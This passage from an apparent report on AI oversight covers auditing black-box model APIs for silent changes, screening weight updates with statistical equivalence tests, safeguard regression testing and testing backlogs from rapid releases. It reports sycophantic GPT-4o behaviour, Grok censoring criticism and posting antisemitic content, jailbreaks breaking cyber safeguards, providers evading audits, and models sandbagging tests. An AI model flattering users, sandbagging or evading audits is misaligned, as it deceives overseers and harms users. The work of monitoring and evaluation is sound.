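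Most services don't reveal log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, revealed them. Their 2026 method needs only the model's output. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model's most likely first tokens are tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, even after a slight change to its weights. With a border input, the first token varies between the tied tokens, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

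To find border inputs, a program sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. At each later check, it collects three more answers per prompt and compares them with the record. An unchanged model that alternates evenly between two tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, so using only one prompt would cause many false alarms. The chance that all five prompts give repeated answers in the same check is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

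Hourly checks with this method would cost about $2 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $67 for the best earlier test that needed only the model's output, which did slightly worse. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes, including Together's switch. But those endpoints charged only about $1.20 per million output tokens on average, so few of them could have served frontier models. The method also fails if a model reasons before it answers and the service hides the reasoning, because the auditor never sees the first token.

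A dishonest company could try to evade these tests by recognising one-letter prompts and answering them consistently, or by sending only some of its customers' requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) covers partial substitution. Its test takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the auditor's own copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes comparing a service's output with that of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. An honest service should produce almost the same tokens as the copy. Both methods need the model's weights, which only M's developer has unless it gives a regulator access.

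### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that did well on most of the company's checks but flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific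 test for sycophancy among its release checks and gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns.

The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

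OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates.

People noticed this change without a statistical test because its effects showed up in ordinary conversations within days. An increase in M's ability to break into computer networks would be much harder to notice, since few customers ask it to do that.

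### Faults and product changes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three faults in the company's serving software. One of them, which began on 5 August, initially sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

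The other two faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could make the system discard the most likely next token. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until Anthropic, believing it had fixed the underlying cause, removed the workaround.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company then developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

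A cheap outside monitor would probably have missed the routing error in its early weeks too. If the monitor sends 24 requests a day and each has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, its chance of encountering the error on a given day is 1 − 0.992²⁴, or about 18%, and one odd answer would not be enough to raise an alarm.

Such a monitor would have missed the March and April 2026 changes to Claude Code for another reason, which is that they affected the programming tool and two related products but not the API, where these tests send their requests. Anthropic also could not reproduce the problems users reported at first, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. It had told users about the lower reasoning effort, though, in a message inside the product.

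Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and that more of its staff will use the same version as the public. Some customers remained unconvinced. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Companies struggle to dispel this kind of suspicion when customers have no way to check what they are running.

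### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

xAI had repeated trouble in 2025 with the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In February an instruction told Grok to censor criticism of Elon Musk, the head of xAI, and Donald Trump, as The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus ...* (2025) recounts. On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every edit.

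Publishing Grok's prompt did not prevent the next incident. PolitiFact reported that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction to the public prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Then on 7 July, a software update made Grok follow old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Anyone reading the public prompt could have seen the weekend's edit, but publishing a prompt does not protect against a fault that gives the model different instructions.

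Testers can use old system prompts to study how a prompt change affects a model's answers. The Decoder reports that The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but gave a definite answer when given the July prompt. A test that only compares Grok's answers on two dates cannot show whether a new prompt or new weights caused a difference.

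### What an alarm can establish

If a monitor detects a change in M's answers on 3 June, customers are probably no longer using exactly what the developer assessed in March. The cause might be new weights, a new prompt or different chips. One of the 37 changes in the log probability study probably reflected only a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens.

The size of the difference doesn't reliably show how important it is either. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a programming test, the distance between their answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. A small update that taught M to exploit software flaws could matter far more than a complete change in its conversational style.

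M could also become less safe without triggering an alarm. Raising its computing limit tenfold might not affect the first token of its reply to "x", and a scaffold that a customer builds would not change the endpoint at all. Outside monitors also cannot access a model that a company uses only internally.

Chauvin and colleagues propose using their cheap tests to decide when to investigate more thoroughly. In the log probability study, suspected changes occurred about 0.86 times per endpoint per year. At that rate, an auditor could afford to rerun M's 200 cyber tasks after every alarm. The rerun would provide the first evidence of whether M had become more dangerous.

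## Screening a weight update before deciding on a full reassessment

Suppose M's developer trains the model further in June and wants to release the new weights. The developer already knows about the change but must decide how much testing it requires. A full reassessment is slow. In the EU code, Samwald and colleagues say that at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and evaluation methods. Developers therefore start with quick checks and run slower ones only if the results don't settle the question.

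### Four tiers of testing

The developer starts by describing the change: the new training data, the method, the amount of compute and the intended effect. This description can settle whether a full reassessment is needed only in trivial cases, such as when the "new" weights are just the March version restored. It mainly helps the developer choose tests. If the developer trained M on cyber tasks, it should run cyber tests regardless of the general benchmark results. But the description records only what the developer meant to do, and an update can have unintended effects, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did.

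The next step is to run automated general benchmarks, which are large sets of machine-marked questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. If M scores about the same as in March on a wide range of them, the developer can rule out a large, broad jump in ability, but not a gain in one particular skill.

Short dangerous capability tests measure those skills more directly. M's developer would rerun its 200 cyber tasks, and perhaps some automated questions about laboratory work, on a copy of M that doesn't refuse. A low score can rule out that M has reached a threshold, as long as the testing brought out M's full ability and any model capable of the real harm could also do the test tasks. A high score doesn't show that M has reached the threshold, because breaking into a practice server is easier than breaking into a defended network. With enough tasks, these tests can also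 rule out that M's skills have improved by more than a chosen amount since March.

The last tier is the full reassessment, which includes expert testing and a new risk decision. The EU code requires testers to be as skilled as the relevant attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, to check the safeguards under attack and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. A full reassessment can't rule out every danger, but if the quick tests have raised a concern, only this tier can give the developer good grounds for releasing the model anyway.

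Screening saves work only if it rarely misses a change that matters. Suppose 2% of M's updates push its risk beyond what the safety justification allows, and screening catches 90% of these and passes 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 20 matter and screening misses 2 of them, while 882 harmless ones pass. An update that passes therefore has a 2 in 884 chance of mattering, or about 0.23%. With the invented costs used earlier, reassessment is worthwhile whenever this probability exceeds 0.2%, so the developer should reassess even the updates that pass. Screening would have to catch a little over 91% of the important changes before the developer could skip reassessing updates that pass.

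### Google DeepMind's change assessments

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to the Gemini models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, describes a sequence much like this one. Version 3.1 dates from April. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google normally carries out a "critical capability assessment", which measures how close the model is to the company's capability thresholds. It repeats this for a later version of the same model if two conditions both hold:

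- The version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
- Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

Google runs a "material capability change assessment", typically at the end of a post-training run, to find out whether performance has risen. Google considers the version's origins, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It compares the version with the last one that had a critical capability assessment, so that small gains across several versions are counted together. It may also run lighter forms of its dangerous capability tests to judge whether an increase matters and to confirm that the model remains below the thresholds.

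This design is efficient, but it relies heavily on the general benchmarks. If the June training made M much better at finding software flaws and slightly worse at mathematics, its average score might not change. Google's staff could still notice the new skill from the description of the training, but the framework doesn't require them to run even the light cyber tests. It also gives no figure for a "material" increase. Google may well run more tests than it has promised, but outsiders can't hold it to those extra tests.

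Google's framework also sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the capability thresholds, in case a model crosses a capability threshold before its next critical capability assessment. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer analysis and a response plan. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document, Gemini 3.1 Pro had additional cyber testing because its predecessor had already reached the alert threshold. That seems right, since a small gain matters more in a model that was already close to the capability threshold. However, if Google concludes that a model is still far from the capability threshold and its risks are acceptable, the response plan may be to move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the alert threshold was badly placed, but it also lets a developer change what triggers closer analysis of its own models.

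### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU code

Appendix 2 of the EU code lets a developer skip some work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so M's June version might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. There are three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
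- On relevant and up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, none of the new model's scores is higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

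The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

This covers more than Google's test does, because it makes the benchmark comparison compulsory and considers safeguards and how the model tends to behave. But read literally, the rule about scores is almost impossible to satisfy. If M hasn't changed at all and its developer runs ten independent benchmarks, each score still has roughly a 50% probability of coming out slightly higher than before by chance, so the probability that none does is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Nearly every decision will therefore depend on the margin of error and on which increases count as minor, and the code gives no number for either. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker called the provision "a pretty broad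 ranging clause".

A reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. Models that were on the market before the code appeared can also serve, even if nobody assessed them to that standard, provided the developer knows them well and has no reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable. Without this exception, there would have been no reference models at first. The exception should matter less over time, because a much stronger model can't have the same scores as one from early 2025.

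A model with this status needs no independent outside evaluation for the risk in question, and a model that qualifies for every risk is exempt from the six-monthly report. If the reference model later loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to rely on a comparison with a model that may no longer count as safe.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

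OpenAI says advances in reasoning have let it produce better models with less training, and so release them more often. It therefore relies on automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", and uses periodic "deep dives" to check that their results are right. A deep dive may involve experts attacking the model, outside evaluators or studies in a biology laboratory.

Suppose M scores below OpenAI's warning threshold on automated biology questions, but an expert finds that it can guide a novice through a difficult procedure. Then the questions or the threshold must be wrong, and every earlier decision that relied on them may be wrong too. A developer that never made this check could keep passing models with a faulty test. But OpenAI sets no interval for deep dives, so its quick tests might go a long time without this check.

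According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company complies with the law, some of the quick tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded in August 2026, from expert assessments and a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

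The best feature of OpenAI's approach is that an inconclusive result counts against the model. Google's two-part test, by contrast, requires a new assessment only if Google believes that a rise has occurred and could matter.

Whether an updated model counts as an advance also depends on which model it is compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025, it published no safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks, but OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's limit. A stronger model can be a good reference if it has been through a full assessment and the new model has equally strong safeguards. But a lower score on many general benchmarks doesn't show that the new model is weaker at every dangerous skill.

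### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the June version of M solves 88 of the 200 cyber tasks, or 44%, up from 40% in March. The 200 tasks matter mainly as a sample of the many that an attacker might attempt, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions in this way. If the developer compares only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is

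√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval, the observed rise plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −6 to +14 points. It includes zero, so the developer could truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But it also includes a rise of 10 points, which would bring M to 100 tasks, the limit the developer set for its safety justification in the earlier example.

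A developer could in fact get the reassuring result by testing badly. With only 20 tasks, it would find no significant difference after almost any update. To show that M has not become materially more capable, the developer has to choose a margin in advance and then demonstrate that the rise is smaller. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes this argument about models that developers have compressed to save computing power, where the concern is a loss of quality. For M, the same reasoning gives a simple procedure:

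1. Before testing, the developer chooses a margin *m*, the largest rise that the safety justification can absorb.
2. It tests both versions and calculates the rise and its standard error.
3. The update passes only if the rise plus 1.645 standard errors is less than *m*.

With M's figures, the sum in the last step is 4 + 1.645 × 4.9, or about 12 points, so the update fails whether the margin is 5 points or 10. Comparing 200 tasks in this way can't rule out an improvement that large, but the result doesn't prove that M has improved by that much.

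The number of tasks needed for each version is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²,

where *p* is the share of tasks that M solves. The figure 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a version whose true rise equals the margin, and 0.842 gives a version with no rise at all an 80% chance of passing. For *p* = 0.40 and *m* = 0.05, the answer is about 1,190 tasks per version, six times as many as M's developer has. If M has really improved by 2 points, which the margin allows, the requirement goes up to about 3,300, because the test then has to distinguish a rise of 2 points from one of 5.

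Doubling the margin to 10 points cuts the requirement to about 300, so a developer is tempted to choose a generous one. The developer should base the margin on the safety justification and fix it before seeing any results. Singh examined 16 published statements that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none relied on a numerical margin set in advance.

The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant difference as important. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' results on English and Korean versions of logic puzzles. Four models showed a significant gap, but each gap was under 5 points, well inside the 10-point margin. A very large test of M might likewise detect a half-point rise that has no bearing on M's safety.

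Tight margins are hard to meet. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested one dated version of GPT-4.1 twice, a year apart, for bias in nine comparisons between groups. It could rule out a change larger than 0.20 standard deviations in five of the nine, but could not rule out a change larger than 0.10 in any of them. For some comparisons, it had too little data to expect to meet the tighter margin. A developer with too little data for a tight margin can still publish the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about their own workings. For M that would be 12 points, which is more informative than "no significant difference".

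### Comparing the two versions task by task

Both versions attempt the same 200 tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The calculation above ignores this because it uses only the totals, as if each version had been given a different set of tasks. The developer can account for it by counting the tasks on which the result changed.

Suppose the June version solves 18 tasks that the March version failed, and fails 10 that the March version solved. The net rise is still 8 tasks, or 4 points, but pairing the results by task reduces the standard error from 4.9 points to 2.6. The smallest rise that the developer can exclude falls from 12 points to about 8, so the update now passes if the margin is 10 points, but still not if it is 5. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty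 by a factor of about 2.2 when models solve half the tasks and one result in ten changes.

In the formula for the number of tasks, the share of results that change replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*). The table gives the requirements for M if its true ability has not risen.

| Comparison | Tasks to rule out a 5-point rise | Tasks to rule out a 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | 1,188 | 297 |
| Paired, 25% of results change | 619 | 155 |
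| Paired, 14% of results change | 347 | 87 |
| Paired, 10% of results change | 248 | 62 |

The share of results that change after a real update is uncertain. In Singh's data on compressed models, the median was 12%. But *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that updates to two small open models reliably changed the results on 21% and 28% of questions, with gains and losses largely cancelling out. If frontier models behave similarly, M's developer would need roughly 500 to 700 tasks to rule out a 5-point rise.

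Repeating each task also helps, because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. In one of Miller's examples, running each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Beyond the Mean* found that single attempts missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and recommends at least three attempts per question. Repeating tasks is often cheaper than writing new cyber tasks, but it can't make 200 tasks represent a wider range of attacks.

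The formulas assume that tasks are independent. If 50 of M's tasks involve the same practice network, one new trick might be enough to solve many of them, and M's developer would learn much less than from the same number of independent tasks. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Changes in the marking can also look like changes in the model. In one case Singh describes, a different rule for extracting answers from the same text raised a model's score from 23% to 57%. If another AI model does the marking, the developer has to keep that model unchanged too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in AI models that grade essays, and every one shifted how severely they graded. M's developer should therefore mark the March and June answers with the same program at the same time. The developer can also check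 the test by running the March version twice and comparing the results, a step that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes in its method. If the two runs seem to differ materially, the fault is in the test.

### Gains that quick tests miss

The most serious objection to screening with general benchmarks, even those with thousands of tasks, is that the average score can stay level while a dangerous skill improves. The results in *Beyond the Mean* make this more plausible, because the subjects in which models gained and lost differed between the two model families. The models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and the study didn't test dangerous skills, so it doesn't show how often this happens in frontier models.

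General benchmarks are useful as an early warning because many dangerous tasks draw on general abilities such as programming and planning, so a large gain will usually raise some general score. They don't remove the need for cyber and biology tests, though. Automated versions of those tests cost little compared with expert work, so M's developer should run them on every update to the weights, even when general scores don't change.

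Tests that have become too easy cause a different problem, because they leave little room for scores to rise. If the March version had solved 196 of the 200 tasks, an update could add at most 2 points, and the developer would "rule out" a 5-point rise even if the model had become much more capable. The EU code's condition on scores has the same weakness, since two models with perfect scores satisfy it however much they differ. The code's requirement for up-to-date benchmarks helps if developers replace tests in time. Developers can also add harder tasks and treat a score near the maximum as a failure to rule out danger.

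Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, because they add cost without helping to show which model is better. This nearly halved the number of questions in one large benchmark they studied. For a safety screen, M's developer can follow this advice for tasks that every version solves, but it should keep the hardest tasks that M has never solved. A first success on one of those may be the earliest sign of a new ability, even though it adds only half a point to the score.

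A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. If the June version were both more capable and more inclined to sandbag, its score could stay at 80. OpenAI plans to use elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. The second option can't be automated easily, since somebody has to judge how far the score might understate that ability. A developer that sees signs of sandbagging should probably send the update to experts.

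### Safeguard regression tests

An update can also weaken a model's safeguards without changing its capabilities. Capability tests won't reveal this, because testers run them on a copy of the model that hardly ever refuses. Whether a weaker safeguard matters depends on the safety justification. M was below the cyber threshold in March, so its developer may not have relied on refusals. For a model above the threshold, the safeguards may be the main reason its release was acceptable.

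The usual check is a regression test, which in software engineering means rerunning old tests to make sure a change hasn't broken anything. The developer keeps a fixed set of harmful requests and known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. It runs them on the old and updated models in the deployed configuration, with all filters on, and compares how often each gives real help. The set should also include harmless requests that look suspicious, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

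Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* includes a comparison of this kind, listing changes in automated safety scores relative to Gemini 3 Pro. Overall, the newer model did better on safety and tone, and its rate of unjustified refusals stayed low. The scores don't include human evaluation or attacks by experts, so they are better evidence about ordinary misbehaviour than about resistance to a determined attacker.

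Such tests need many attempts when the safeguards have to be very reliable. Suppose a developer's justification assumes that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round the safeguards succeed. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident of this, because at a success rate of 1% the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% succeed takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even a 0.1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless monitoring stops the attacker first.

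The calculation also assumes that the test attempts resemble real ones. Old jailbreaks are a poor substitute for real attempts, since the developer may have trained the new version to resist exactly those prompts. Adding newly written attacks to every round makes the test more realistic but harder to compare with the previous one. M's developer could restore the comparison by also running the new attacks on the March version.

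If only the safeguards have weakened, the developer may not have to repeat the whole assessment. It can repair the filter or retrain the model to refuse, and then test the repaired safeguards thoroughly, with experts trying to break them. But if the repair involves more training, it produces new weights, and the developer has to run the capability tests again.

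## Testing when new versions arrive every few weeks

M's developer assessed one version in March and screened one update in June. The largest developers now release models much more often. A process that works for a single update can fail if the next version is ready before testers have finished with the last one.

### How often developers release models

The table covers the year to 18 November 2026. It leaves out models specialised for coding, security, speech or images, and models that only selected partners could use. Numbers in brackets are days since the same company's previous entry.

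| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar (2 to 3 months) | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb (73) | Gemini 3 Flash, 17 Dec (29) |
| GPT-5.4 mini and nano, 17 Mar (12) | Sonnet 4.6, 17 Feb (12) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb (64) |
| GPT-5.5, 24 Apr (38) | Opus 4.7, 16 Apr (58) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3 Mar (12) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, 9 Jul (76) | Opus 4.8, 28 May (42) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 May (77) |
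| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep (56) | Fable 5, 9 Jun (12) | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, 21 Jul (63) |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 Sep (19) | Sonnet 5, 30 Jun (21) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 Aug (23) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 Sep (7) | Opus 5, 24 Jul (24) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2 Sep (20) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 Oct (27) | Fable 5.1, 1 Sep (39) | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct (41) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 Nov (22) | Opus 5.5, 22 Sep (21) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 Nov (28) |
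| | Sonnet 5.5, 28 Sep (6) | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 12 Nov (2) |
| | Haiku 5.5, 7 Oct (9) | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 Nov (6) |
| | Fable 5.2, 9 Nov (33) | |

Most of the dates come from the companies' own logs: OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and the list Google (2026) keeps for developers. The dates for Fable 5.2 and Google's November models come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the date of GPT-6.2, and 9to5Mac places GPT-5.2 in December.

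Anthropic had a release every 29 days on average, and Google every 33. OpenAI averaged one every 32 days from March onwards. The pace rose during the year, with 15 of the 35 release dates falling after the end of August, five for each company.

Some of these releases were small, cheap models that probably added little danger, but the table also misses many changes. Between 5 May and 7 October, OpenAI released five successive snapshots under the name "chat-latest", which points to the model in ChatGPT. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it fixed a fault that had made them worse at understanding images. It also advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Some entries in the log don't involve new weights. In February, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the model.

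Versions also disappear quickly. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, and by 8 October it was sending requests for that model to 3.8 Flash. An outside laboratory that spent two months testing 3.7 Flash would have published its results after the model was no longer available on Google's main service for developers.

### How long testers get

A full assessment can easily take longer than the gap between two releases. The EU code's figure is at least 20 business days, or four weeks. Developers can work faster. OpenAI needed only expert assessments and a few days of evaluations to conclude that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. But a developer can reach a cautious conclusion like that quickly because it doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

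Some people have complained that developers hurry their testing. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, answered that automation had let the company strike "a good balance".

GPT-5.6 gives a rough idea of how much time outsiders had for testing in 2026. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited the model to trusted partners so that the government could assess its capabilities (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #77*). The preview began on 26 June and the public release followed 13 days later, according to Evertune (2026), a company that tracks model releases. Testers may have had more than 13 days if they had access before the preview.

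In testing before the public release, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks "within hours". Such jailbreaks work for almost any request of a given kind. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the release. A few hours can be enough to show that a safeguard is weak, but showing that the repaired safeguard is strong takes much longer, and testers can't start until after the repair, when less time remains.

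Outside testers may also receive a version that differs from the final product. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI thought some early product reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to GPT-6.2. Safety testers who work on an early version have the same problem.

Tests are getting longer as models improve. The 32-step network attack that the institute uses would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If M's developer wanted to compare M with five experts on a similar exercise, it would need about 100 hours of their time for that one task.

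Money is probably a lesser constraint. At the invented price of $1 million used earlier, assessing each of the 13 Claude releases in the table would have cost $13 million. A large developer could pay that, but it might struggle to find enough people who can judge whether a model would really help someone make a biological weapon.

### The queue

Suppose M's developer finishes a new version every four weeks and has one team, which needs six weeks for a full assessment. The team starts on the first version in week 0 and finishes in week 6. The second version has been ready since week 4, so it has already waited two weeks, and its result arrives in week 12, eight weeks after it was ready. The team falls two weeks further behind with each version. For version *n*, the time from being ready to having a result is

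6*n* − 4(*n* − 1) = 2*n* + 4 weeks.

In a year, the developer produces 13 versions and the team finishes testing eight. The result for the thirteenth arrives 30 weeks after it was ready, and by then the developer has produced seven more.

A developer that waits for each result before releasing a version ensures that nobody uses an untested model, but it has to slow down or skip versions. If it doesn't wait, customers use each new version for longer and longer before anyone has fully assessed it. The developer can also avoid a test less visibly, by deciding that a change isn't "material". Most rules leave that decision to the developer, and a growing queue of tests gives it a strong reason to decide this way.

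Real releases come in clusters, which makes the queue worse. Suppose each Claude model in the table was ready for a six-week assessment on its release date. A single team would finish assessing Fable 5.2 in late June 2027, 227 days after its launch. Two teams would have enough capacity on average, but four of the 13 models would still have to wait. Haiku 5.5 would wait longest, at 27 days, because Anthropic released three models within 15 days in September and October. With three teams, the only delay would be six days.

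### Ways to keep up

Adding teams shortens the queue without making the tests less thorough, but each version still needs six weeks of assessment. A developer can save some of that time by starting on an unfinished version while training continues, but the version it assesses may then differ from the one it releases. For example, the early and later versions of Claude Mythos Preview performed very differently on the 32-step attack. A developer that starts early should at least rerun its quick tests on the final weights.

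Automated tests reduce the number of versions that reach the team. If screening sends a share *f* of versions to a full assessment, the team keeps up on average as long as

6*f* ≤ 4,

or no more than two versions in three. If screening passes three versions in four, the team gets one every 16 weeks and has ten weeks left over. It could use some of them to check whether the quick tests are any good, as OpenAI means to do with its deep dives. This is the cheapest remedy, but a developer under pressure to release will be tempted to accept a screening test that misses more.

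Assessing a family of models together also saves a lot of work. A team can fully assess the most capable member and let the result cover any relatives that are weaker at every dangerous skill and equally well safeguarded. The 13 Claude releases in the table share eight version numbers, and eight six-week assessments take 48 weeks, so one team could just about manage them.

However, the version number doesn't show which relatives those are. GPT-6.1 had a Sol and a Terra but no Astra, so the family had no flagship to assess. Google described Gemini 4 Argon in October as its most capable model, then released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later and called it a frontier model too, so an assessment of Argon would not obviously cover Carbon. Cheaper models can also catch up with expensive ones. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work", which leaves open whether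 it is better at some of the rest. M's developer would have to run the cyber and biology tests on every member of the family before relying on the assessment of the strongest one.

Slower releases would remove the queue. If M's developer released a version every six weeks instead of every four, its one team could assess them all. The usual objection is competition. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund summarise Anthropic's argument that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones and lose its ability to do safety research. They think the underlying problem is real, but that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

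The newsletter writer Andrey reported that OpenAI slowed its releases after AI agents breached real companies. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* says that OpenAI promised to reassess how it develops frontier models after the Hugging Face break-in, and that it offered Astra to selected organisations first. The release dates show little slowing, though. GPT-6 Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6, a shorter gap than the one before, and OpenAI released models on four more dates in the following 75 days. OpenAI may have held back other models that the public never heard about.

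Governments can also force a delay. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, because of US government restrictions. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

A staged release is a compromise that gives testers more time while a small group already uses the model. According to Evertune, Google gave Gemini 4 to vetted cyber defenders on 30 September, 13 days before the general release of Argon. The GPT-5.6 preview also lasted 13 days. That time is useful, but it is less than a third of a six-week assessment.

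### How small changes add up

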